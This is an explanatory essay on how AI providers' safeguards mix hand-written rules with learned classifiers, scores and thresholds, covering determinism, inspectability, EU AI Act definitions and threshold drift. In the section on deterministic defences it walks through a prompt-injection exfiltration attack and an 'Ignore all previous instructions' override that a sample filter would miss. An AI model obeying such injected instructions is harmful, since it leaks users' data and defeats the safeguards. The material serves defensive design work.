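# Hidden learned components in rule-based AI safeguards

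## The safeguards around an AI model and the case for rule-based ones

Companies that offer AI models to the public place safeguards around them to prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but these safeguards operate outside the model. They control who may open an account, which requests reach the model, which answers reach the customer and who loses access.

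Many safeguards are rule-based layers, in which the developer writes the decision as explicit conditions, such as "block if the address is on the list". Others are learned, so an algorithm fitted them to data and nobody wrote down the conditions under which they act. In practice, a rule may act on a number that a trained model produced or a list that it compiled, and the model's errors then pass through the rule. Large developers recommend rule-based layers because people can read, test and predict them, so it matters how far this remains true when a layer contains learned parts.

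### From sign-up to the first answer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, have published enough to trace a customer's path through such a service. Their checks differ, so the path combines details from both companies.

A customer who opens a Claude account goes through a location check. Anthropic supports only certain regions, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. A pop-up may then ask her to verify her payment method. She can dismiss it for 24 hours, after which it returns. Anthropic's *Why am I being asked to verify my payment method?* (2026) explains how to respond to the pop-up but not what triggers it.

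Some customers also go through an identity check by an outside company, Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the requirements, so customers can read them in advance. They need an original government document with their photograph, such as a passport or driver's licence, and possibly a live selfie. Photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and student cards are not accepted. Customers cannot learn from the page how Persona decides whether a passport shown to the camera is genuine.

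A rate limit caps how many requests or actions a service accepts in a given period or task. AI agents are systems that act through other software instead of only writing text. For these, GitHub recommends capping the number of tool calls per request so that an agent stuck in a loop cannot run forever.

A word filter compares the text of her request with a blocklist, a list of items that a safeguard refuses. Microsoft lets businesses that build on its models write their own blocklists of up to 10,000 terms each. A term can be an exact string or a text pattern that covers many strings, and a new term takes about five minutes to take effect. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made profanity list. Blocklists can also hold web addresses. When Claude searches the web, Anthropic and its outside search provider both block certain addresses, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency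 Report* (2026).

A content classifier handles the same request differently. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* openly describes the company's main filters as neural classification models. They check for four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and assign a severity level of safe, low, medium or high. A score is a number that a model gives to a person, request or item, and a severity level is a coarse kind of score. The threshold is the value at which a score or count triggers an action. Microsoft sets it at medium by default for all four harms, in both requests and answers.

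A blocklist with the single entry "bomb" would misjudge two sentences that Microsoft uses to illustrate its violence scale. It would block the harmless "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" because the word appears there, which is a false positive. The other sentence is a proposal to phone in a threat against a hospital, from someone who has the explosives ready. It doesn't contain the word "bomb", so the filter would let it through, which is a false negative. Microsoft's scale rates the thank-you as safe and the threat as high, so a classifier that followed the scale would get both right. Only testing can show whether the trained model follows it in a given case. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing, and adds that it specifically trained and tested these text models on eight languages and that quality may vary in others.

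Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had given the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model a larger "safety margin" than those on earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic accepted that this would block more harmless work in exchange for more confidence that the classifiers would catch dangerous work.

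*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has either fine-tuned for the task or instructed to do it. When one of them detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. Microsoft's filters return an error for a blocked request and cut off a blocked answer. If the filtering system is down or too slow, however, the request goes through unfiltered, and the reply includes an error message saying so. A rule such as "block anything above the threshold" therefore holds only when the classifier has run.

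If the customer had uploaded an image, Anthropic would have checked it with both a list and a classifier. Anthropic compares the hashes of uploaded images, which are short codes computed from the files, with databases of known child sexual abuse material. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, from January to June 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them. Another 2,018 came from a machine-learned classifier that looks for material not yet in the databases, which hash matching could not have found.

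### From a flag to a ban

A usage alarm looks for patterns over time, such as a customer repeatedly tripping the filters, instead of judging single messages. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring on Azure scores a customer's behaviour by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the pattern suggests intent, as repeated jailbreak attempts do (requests worded to get round a model's restrictions). The frequency and severity come from the content classifiers, so the behaviour score depends partly on their scores. Anthropic compares signs such as a sudden spike in an account's activity with typical usage.

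Next, Microsoft by default has AI models review a sample of the flagged material. Employees step in when the automated review does not reach the required confidence in a complex case, or when it is unavailable. They confirm or correct the finding under written guidelines. Once the review confirms what Microsoft calls a threshold of abusive behaviour, for which it gives no figure, the company emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. If the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access.

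In the last step of that chain, Microsoft contacts customers who pass the threshold, and they may lose their accounts. This step looks like a rule, but it depends on a classifier's severity levels, a score computed partly from those levels, a second model's assessment and perhaps an employee's judgment. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends a similar arrangement to businesses that build on the company's models. It suggests that they consider blocking users whose content the safety systems frequently flag, and that they offer an appeal where appropriate.

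Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In the same period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. That ratio doesn't measure the error rate for all bans, because appeals came to only about 3.5% of the number of bans, and people may not appeal because they broke the rules, don't care about the ban, or have a second account.

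### Why developers want rules

Developers openly present only the content classifiers on this path as machine-learned, and word filters are usually described as rule-based. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, an online summary of design advice for agents, lists blocklists, input length limits and text-pattern filters as "simple deterministic measures", separate from the classifiers. Deterministic means, roughly, that the same input always produces the same output. Identity, location and rate checks seem to belong with these measures, since a provider can state them as conditions. Usage alarms and human review are harder to place because the final trigger may be a fixed threshold, but much scoring and judgment comes before it.

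The strongest arguments for deterministic layers come from work on indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI model will later process. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the system includes a model that behaves unpredictably. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees".

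One of Microsoft's examples shows what such a guarantee covers. A user asks a model to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions. These tell the model to collect private data from the conversation and write an image link that points to the attacker's server, with the data encoded in the address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Nobody yet knows how to detect every such injection deterministically, which Microsoft calls an open research problem. But Microsoft could stop data from leaving through image links, even when an attacker has fooled the model.

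OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its own product in 2026. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting that "deterministically disables" tools an attacker could use to extract data. Web browsing, for instance, works only on stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Where OpenAI cannot give strong guarantees of this kind, it turns some features off entirely.

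Google's version covers an agent's actions more generally. As Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, describe it, a "policy engine" sits outside the model and intercepts each action before it happens. The engine checks the action against predefined rules and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Their example is a spending limit: block any purchase over $500, and ask the user about purchases between $100 and $500. They argue that this gives "reliable and predictable hard limits" and is "testable and auditable". A model, by contrast, may behave differently on the same input. (The abstract on Google's research site, by Díaz and Olive, calls the whole framework "aspirational", so it is partly a statement of direction.)

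Together, these developers give three reasons for using rules. A rule gives the same decision on the same input, so a $501 purchase that fails today will also fail tomorrow. People can read and test the rule before anyone depends on it. When the rule blocks something, they can trace the block to a condition. Microsoft's word filter makes this partly possible. Its error message names the blocklist that caused the block, but in Microsoft's sample reply it does not name the entry, and a list may have 10,000 entries.

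The argument for reading rules before deployment is easiest to judge on an actual rule. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, warn that instructions in a system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, are only "soft constraints" that an attacker can get round. They instead publish a short program that checks text before it reaches a customer-service agent and blocks any that contains a card number, a secret key or a phrase from a list of known tricks. The program comes with four tests for developers to run whenever they change the prompt or the model.

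The article's opening example is an attacker who writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands $10,000 back on a $149 order. The filter's phrase list includes "ignore previous instructions" and "ignore all safety", but neither phrase appears in the attacker's message. The list also has "10,000.00", but the attacker wrote "$10,000". As printed, the filter would therefore pass this attack on to the model, although all four tests succeed. Another rule would still stop a simple $10,000 payout, because it blocks any update to the orders database that doesn't contain the text "149.00". That rule would also block an $80 refund and report that the amount exceeds the order limit.

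This example is a demonstration, not a finished product. Its faults weaken the case for rules less than they might seem to, because anyone who can follow a dozen lines of code can find them in advance without running the model. But the example does show that a rule can do exactly what it states and still fail to stop the attack.

The proponents do not claim that rules are enough. Díaz and colleagues concede that it is hard to write policies for a very large range of actions, and that a rule may block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one in situations its writers did not foresee. For example, sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for or may be data theft, and the two are hard to distinguish with a simple rule. In *A practical guide to building AI agents*, OpenAI likens a traditional rules engine to a checklist and recommends agents for work that such rules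 handle badly. Google and Microsoft both advise combining deterministic and probabilistic defences.

Anyone who knows the price can tell what the $500 rule will decide. In the same passage, Díaz and colleagues offer another rule, under which an agent that has just processed data from "a known suspicious source" may not send email outside the organisation unless the user approves. This rule is just as easy to read, but people can't apply it without knowing which sources count as suspicious and who or what put them on the list. Some newer rules leave even more open. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that a "semantic policy engine" in Google's cloud now checks an agent's proposed actions against the user's intent and against rules in plain language. Something has to interpret those rules, so a person must read more than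 the rules themselves to know what such a layer will do.

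## Deterministic, learned and inspectable: three separate properties

Developers who recommend "deterministic" safeguards usually assume that the output will be repeatable, that a person wrote the rule, and that other people can read it and know what it will do. These are separate properties. A safeguard can be deterministic even if it was learned, and a person can write a rule that others can't read. The three are easy to treat as one property because a rule such as a $500 spending limit has them all.

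### Deterministic

A safeguard is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its complete input and its configuration are the same. A deterministic rate limit may still accept a request at noon and refuse an identical one a minute later, because its complete input includes the count of earlier requests. A deterministic blocklist may also give a new answer after someone edits it, because the list is part of its configuration.

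A neural network can be deterministic too. Once training ends, the network is a long series of additions, multiplications and other fixed operations. If a developer freezes its learned numbers and turns off random choice, it should always give the same answer to the same input. Language models normally pick each piece of text partly at random, but at a setting called temperature zero they always pick the most likely piece. In practice, the same prompt can still produce different answers at this setting.

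The variation starts with rounding. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Companies that run language models process different customers' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions, so other customers' requests are in effect part of the input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still give a customer varying answers, because the same request can land in different batches. Hardware can also change the answer, and users often have no control over it, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out.

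Engineers can remove this variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic models but reports that custom code has produced bit-for-bit identical outputs across repeated runs and changing batches, with some drawbacks. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit. The variation also matters less for a classifier that only has to block or allow, because tiny rounding differences change its decision only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

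A frozen network is deterministic and learned, and nobody can read it. If it misjudges a sentence, it will misjudge that sentence every time. A rule can also be written by a person and readable by anyone without being deterministic, such as "Send one request in a hundred, chosen at random, to a reviewer."

### Learned

A component is learned if an algorithm fitted its content to data, rather than a person writing it. This definition concerns only the component's origin, so a learned component can look simple. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes several that fit on a few lines.

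One example is a scorecard that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. Two other lines can each add a point. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests has a total of 1, which the card converts to a risk of 50.0%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. The printed risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(1−t)), where t is the total. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the features and the points, though the card looks like something a committee might have agreed on.

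Another algorithm, CORELS, produced a list of three if-then rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin remarks that it "looks like a rule of thumb". CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

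If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The list is short because someone decided how much accuracy to give up for brevity. That decision is a tuned judgment, meaning that a person adjusts it by experience, without a derivation that others could check.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 inputs and that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS, and it did not come from a standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin judges from the documentation that people could read the model if its owner published it, but it remains secret, while anyone can read the three learned rules.

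A rule base with no hidden components can also be hard to inspect if it is very large. A filter of 30,000 hand-written lines is an example, even if each line is clear. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton bases this argument on the limits of human attention and does not measure it on real rule bases. According to *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a very large number of simple rules would prevent a person from working out the decision in their head. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) adds that such models become harder to maintain as the number of rules grows.

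A person with a checklist has none of the three properties in full. She may tick a box one day and leave it empty the next for the same case. No algorithm fitted her judgment to data, so it is not learned in the sense used here, but nobody wrote it down either. Others can read the checklist without knowing how she will apply it. Lipton notes that people can explain their decisions afterwards, but that the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. He gives the example of college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality", and these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

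### Inspectable: four questions

Inspectability is how far an outsider with access can read a safeguard, predict its decisions, trace where its parts came from and check that it serves its purpose. A safeguard can do well on one of these and badly on another, so calling it "transparent" or "opaque" doesn't show which of them an outsider can do. Lipton made the same complaint about "interpretability" in 2016, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still found the term ill-defined and said that people often treat it as a single property.

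Lipton separates three kinds of transparency. Decomposability means each part of a model has an intuitive explanation, which is close to being able to read it. Simulatability means a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time and so predict the output. Algorithmic transparency means people understand the training procedure, for example whether it will always settle on one solution. Understanding the procedure helps with tracing, but an outsider would still not know who set a particular threshold or why.

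An inspectable rule is one that people can read. For Lipton, this requires understandable inputs as well as an understandable formula. "All patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but a short formula over anonymous or heavily processed inputs does not. "Block if the risk score is above 0.8" also fails unless the reader knows what goes into the score. Reading a rule can also reveal what it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and they could see it at once if the model were public.

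**Can one predict its output?** Anyone with a copy of a frozen network can predict its output exactly by running it, but each run covers only one input and reveals little about cases nobody thought to try. A more demanding test is whether a person can work out the output from the rule itself. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this by showing people formulas, asking multiple-choice questions about the output and counting the correct answers.

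A person might be able to follow a single case through a rule base too large for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton distinguishes the size of a whole model from the work needed for one decision. For example, a balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with a million endings reaches any one of them in about 20 questions.

Conflicting rules are a bigger obstacle. Suppose one rule allows purchases under $500 and another blocks purchases from accounts opened today. A $300 purchase from a new account matches both rules, and the reader can't tell from the rules which one takes precedence. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts in rule sets that common software tools had learned from public data. Among pairs of rules with different outcomes, about half could conflict in the rule sets learned by Orange, and 99% could in those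 learned by Boomer, which deliberately combines overlapping rules to gain accuracy.

Putting the rules in order, so that the first match wins, settles the conflicts but makes the outcome harder to explain. To explain why the fortieth rule applied, a reader has to know why the first 39 did not. Siala and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is NP-hard to find a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome of such a list, so no known method is fast in every case.

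These results concern learned rules, and hand-written ones may conflict more or less often. The results also partly favour rules, because explicit conditions let a program search for conflicts between two rules before anyone uses them, by checking whether any possible case satisfies the conditions of both. For Orange's rule sets, averaging 175 rules each, this search typically took little more than a minute, although the full analysis of 12 of the 127 sets exceeded a one-hour limit.

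The text of a rule is a poor guide to where its parts came from. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records. An algorithm chose the features and the boundaries between bands for one scorecard, while people chose them for the other with the help of tables of statistics. Logistic regression, a standard method, then fitted the weights behind the points in both scorecards.

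Both cards give 8 points to a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late. For one late payment they subtract 13 and 14 points, and for two or more they subtract 28 and 29. Nobody could tell from these scores which card was made by hand and which was automated. The income bands offer a clue, since the hand-made card has boundaries at 3,000 and 5,000 and the automated one at 3,332.5 and 3,920.5. But if someone rounded the automated card's boundaries, only the development records would show the difference.

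A rule that is easy to read can still be hard to check. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. This pattern held in the data because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive. "Asthma lowers the risk" is easy to read and apply, but seeing the danger in it requires knowing how hospitals treat patients with asthma.

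Rudin is more optimistic than Lipton about how often developers can have a model that is both readable and accurate. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes application that needed a fully black-box model. Lipton cites a case in which simple linear models came close to neural networks only with inputs so heavily engineered that the models were no longer readable. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as an account's age and number of past violations. A short scorecard seems much less likely to replace a trained classifier for the text of a chatbot request, which is not structured this way.

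### Five places where learning or judgment can enter

Many rule-based layers fit a simple pattern:

**Block x if s(x) ≥ τ or x ∈ L, unless H overrides.**

The case to decide, such as a request, a file or an account, is x. Its score is s(x), and the threshold is τ. L is a blocklist, and x ∈ L means x is on it. H is the human reviewer who can lift a block. Learning or judgment can enter through s, τ, L or H, or through the wording that connects them.

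| Part of the rule | When a person supplies it | When an algorithm supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An input, s(x) | Staff rate the case, or define a simple count of past violations | A classifier estimates how likely the case is to be harmful |
| A number, τ | A manager picks 0.80 by experience | A program picks the value with the fewest errors on past cases |
| The entries of a list, L | Staff add each item | A classifier finds and adds items |
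| The text ("if", "or", "unless") | An engineer writes it | An algorithm such as CORELS constructs it |
| Exceptions, H | A reviewer decides | A model advises the reviewer or takes over some cases |

The rule allows a request that scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.80 and is not on the list. It would block the same request if engineers retrained the classifier and the score rose to 0.83, if a manager lowered the threshold to 0.60, or if an automated process added the request to the list. A reviewer could then let the request through. None of this requires editing the rule. Replacing "or" with "and" in the rule could matter just as much, because it would then block only listed requests that also score high.

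The "or" also combines the errors of the two tests. If the score wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases and the list wrongly catches 0.5%, the rule blocks between 1% and 1.5% of harmless cases before any review, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A harmful case gets through only if both tests miss it or the reviewer wrongly lifts the block.

An input can be wrong even if it was not learned from data. People type in the COMPAS inputs by hand, and Rudin calculates that with an error rate of 1% per input, more than half of all forms would contain a mistake. With 130 independent inputs, about 73% would. A system written by hand can also contain numbers fitted by an algorithm. In the spam filter SpamAssassin, for example, people write the tests and an algorithm sets the points they carry.

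The outcome can depend so heavily on s(x) that the score may amount to the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has taken this view of credit scores under data protection law. According to Cutter's *Explain Yourself*, the court ruled that a score can itself be a "decision" if the company receiving it draws strongly on it when entering into or ending a contract.

### How EU law separates AI from fixed rules

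Duties under the EU's AI Act, such as documenting how a high-risk system works, depend on whether software counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The amendments of July 2026 left this definition unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

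The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its ‘guidelines’ for defining ‘artificial intelligence systems’* reported, and issued the final text that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

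Some of the examples in the guidelines follow the distinction between learned and hand-written systems. Spam filters and fraud detectors trained on labelled examples count as AI, while a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month does not. But early medical expert systems count as AI even though people wrote down the knowledge in them, because the software draws conclusions from that knowledge. A program that always predicts the historical average does not count, even though the average is calculated from data. The legal category therefore matches neither "learned" nor "hard to inspect".

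A threshold fitted to data is a good test of where the Act draws the line between rules defined by people and AI systems. Suppose a company suspends any account with at least τ failed logins in a week. If an engineer sets τ at 10 from experience, people alone have defined the rule, so on a plain reading it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. Now suppose a program instead tries every whole number from 1 to 99 on past accounts that staff have labelled as hijacked or not, and the number with the fewest errors is also 10. This threshold is a learned component because an algorithm fitted it to data, but has the company built an AI system?

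Recital 12 describes inference as including the ability to derive models from data, and the guidelines say that basic data processing involves no learning at any stage of a system's life. Both points favour classifying a system with a single learned cut-off as AI. But the guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". This exclusion seems to fit better, because a single cut-off is one of the simplest things a system can learn.

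Poretschkin and Naeven offer a finer scale. At Level 0, people fix everything. At Level 1, data determine the numbers in a fixed formula, and at Level 2, they determine which of several fixed alternatives is used. At Level 3, data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree, and at Level 4 they also shape the features, as in a deep neural network. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that Level 0 systems are certainly not AI under the Act and that systems at Levels 3 and 4 can infer in the Act's sense, while Levels 1 and 2 remain unclear.

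The fitted threshold looks like Level 1, but it is also a decision tree with a single split, and they note that choosing one or two splits from a list is at most Level 2. If a cut can fall at any whole number from 1 to 99, there are 99 ways to place one cut and more than 71 million ways to place five, so choosing gradually becomes construction as cuts are added. A single threshold is in the unclear zone under either description.

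The guidelines do little to clear this up. In a paragraph that appears to exclude logistic regression, the Commission writes that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that, under Recital 12, the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties observes that the guidelines exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation, yet describe optimising a cost function as a typical objective of an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, found no obvious logic behind the examples and said the guidelines magnified the recital's contradictions about human-defined rules.

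For many AI safeguards, the classification will not depend on the status of the threshold. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that one must look at the whole workflow, and they classify a system by its most strongly learned part. If τ applies to a trained classifier's score, the safeguard resembles the guidelines' example of a spam filter, however τ was chosen. The classification is most doubtful for fitted thresholds on plain counts, such as the failed logins.

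In Poretschkin and Naeven's analysis, a fitted result still counts as learned after small adjustments, but not if a person discards it and sets new cut points. If the program had suggested 9 and an employee had entered 10 to be on the safe side, it would be hard to say whether she had adjusted the result or replaced it.

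## Rules that act on a learned score

The learned part of a safeguard is most often the input to a rule that a person wrote. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, sells a fraud-prevention service called Radar that works this way. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* lists a default rule that blocks a payment "if :risk_level: = 'highest'". Another sends payments with an elevated risk level to a person for review. Any shop owner can read these rules but can't predict which payments they will block or send for review without the model that sets the risk level.

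The risk level comes from a score between 0 and 99, a trained model's estimate of how likely the payment is to end in a fraudulent dispute or a fraud warning from the card's issuer. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists default thresholds of 65 or above for elevated and 75 or above for highest. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the overall risk level on a payment's details page is based on the highest of up to three scores, while the rule uses only one of them. A payment can therefore appear as "Highest" even though the rule for "highest" does not apply to it.

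Stripe is phasing out this default rule. Merchants instead choose a preference such as "Maximize protection" or "Maximize revenue", and Radar sets the blocking thresholds. An optional control blocks more payments when a model detects a wave of fraud and relaxes again afterwards. Stripe has also changed a simpler rule, which blocked any payment that failed the card's security code check. Since December 2024, it has offered new customers a version that exempts payments it rates as low risk. Merchants can still write their own rules with fixed cut-offs.

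AI developers can build the same kind of rule on OpenAI's free moderation model, which scores text and images for categories such as harassment and violence. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so it warns that rules relying on its scores may need recalibration.

### The same rule after an update

Suppose a shop blocks every payment that scores 75 or above, and the vendor then retrains the model. The scores in this table are invented.

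| Payment | Old score | Old decision | New score | New decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular customer on a new phone | 81 | Block | 58 | Allow |
| First order, shipped abroad | 69 | Allow | 79 | Block |
| Tenth card tried in an hour | 96 | Block | 97 | Block |
| Usual monthly order | 8 | Allow | 5 | Allow |

The rule blocks two of the four payments both times, so a manager who watched only the total wouldn't notice that the regular customer can now pay and the first-time customer can't. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017), an engineering post from a fraud-detection company, acknowledges that individual scores "may change dramatically" when the company changes models, even if the overall share of blocked users stays the same. Some of these changes are desirable, since a more accurate model has to score some people differently.

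Turnover in a ranked list can be large when the ranking is rebuilt. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles* (2026) describes a system that ranks health-care providers for fraud review and rebuilds the ranking every quarter. The reported overlaps imply that only about 350 to 370 of the top 1,000 providers stayed on the list from one quarter to the next. The underlying data also changed between quarters, so the rebuilding alone doesn't account for all of the turnover.

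### Why a fixed threshold goes stale

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), writing as Google engineers in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, warned that people often set thresholds by hand, and that an old threshold may be invalid once the model updates on new data. The practical meaning of a threshold of 0.9 depends on how a particular model distributes its scores. In an example from *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), 0.9 might pick out the riskiest 1% of transactions under one version and 5% or 0.1% under the next.

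In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the classifier or its threshold. Across 18 tests on public models, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

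The classifier still ranked prompts almost exactly as well as before. The probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, a common measure of ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, more harmless prompts cross the threshold but the order of the scores stays the same, so a vendor that tests only the ranking will miss the problem.

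A threshold can become outdated even if the model isn't retrained. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) reports that converting a money-laundering detector to another file format rounded its numbers slightly. At the existing threshold, the converted model would have raised 12% more alerts. Labels can also change. Stripe (2025) changed one fraud field in its card-issuing product so that existing records marked "high" now appear as "elevated". A rule that looked for "high" would no longer match them.

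Sculley and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to let a program learn the threshold from fresh test data. The threshold will only be as good as the goal the program is given. In an early version of *KONTOGRAPH*, a mistake in the specified costs made the program rank a threshold that caught 2.7% of the targeted payments above one that caught 97%.

Fraud vendors often can't reset the thresholds because their customers keep them in their own systems. Sift and Feedzai, the company behind MUSE, instead reshape the new model's scores to match the old distribution:

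**public score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(raw score))**

Here F_new gives the share of cases that score at or below a given value under the new model, and F_old⁻¹ gives the old-model score with that same share at or below it. If 99% of cases score below 0.6 on the new model and 99% scored below 0.9 on the old one, the mapping turns 0.6 into 0.9. A customer's rule that blocks scores of 0.9 or above then still blocks 1% of cases. Sift needed about 300,000 scores to record one distribution precisely enough.

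Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, instead keeps the share of harmless cases that a threshold flags constant. After each release, Berlin adjusts the scores so that 0.5 always corresponds to one false positive per 1,000 harmless cases. Getting within 25% of that target takes about 64,000 harmless examples. In Berlin's test on card payments, the rate was 0.1005% against a target of 0.1%, but the test covered one model on one dataset, not a series of updates.

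These methods keep the number of blocks or false alarms steady, but the people affected can change. They also make updates harder for a customer to notice. Correia and colleagues aim for updates that need no client "intervention or awareness". *zScore-N* (2026) describes a reputation score for cryptocurrency wallets in which a neural network replaces a formula. Companies that use the score see the same range and labels as before, and do not need to know which mechanism produced it. A company's rule that relies on the score could therefore gain a learned component without anyone there editing the rule.

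### Location and reputation

Rules about internet addresses can also depend on estimates. A provider that refuses accounts from unsupported countries may look up the customer's address in a location database. Registries record which organisation holds a block of addresses, but that organisation may use them in another country. Database companies therefore estimate locations using other evidence, such as how long signals take to reach an address. If the customer connects through a virtual private network, the provider sees the network's address instead of hers, so even a correct database entry can give the wrong country. The accuracy of a regional limit therefore depends on the location data, even when the list of supported countries is public and unambiguous.

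A reputation rule, such as "block addresses with a bad reputation", depends on a record of past spam or attacks and on a decision about how much of either makes a reputation bad. Both the record and the decision may come from a person or a trained model.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its bot detector scores requests from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and Cloudflare's *Bot scores* classifies requests that score 2 to 29 as likely automated. A trained model produces most of the scores. Customers write their own rules that use them, such as "block if the score is below 30".

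The model relies on a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to score a request. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it across its whole network so that the detector could keep up with new bots. Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail how the file brought down much of the network.

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that supplied the file. The query that listed the features did not specify a database, so it now found a second copy of the same tables and returned duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features. The software reserved memory for at most 200, and the faulty file exceeded that limit.

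Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that passes requests to websites, to a new one. On the new proxy, the bot-detection module crashed when it read the file, and visitors got error pages. On the old proxy, requests kept flowing, but all of them received a bot score of zero. Zero is outside the normal scale and means that the detector did not evaluate the request, but a rule that blocks every score below 30 still blocks it as if it were the most bot-like score possible. Customers with bot-blocking rules would have seen many false positives, while customers on the old proxy whose rules did not use the score were unaffected.

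The blocking rules worked exactly as written. A rule that blocked only scores from 1 to 29 would have had the opposite problem of letting every bot through.

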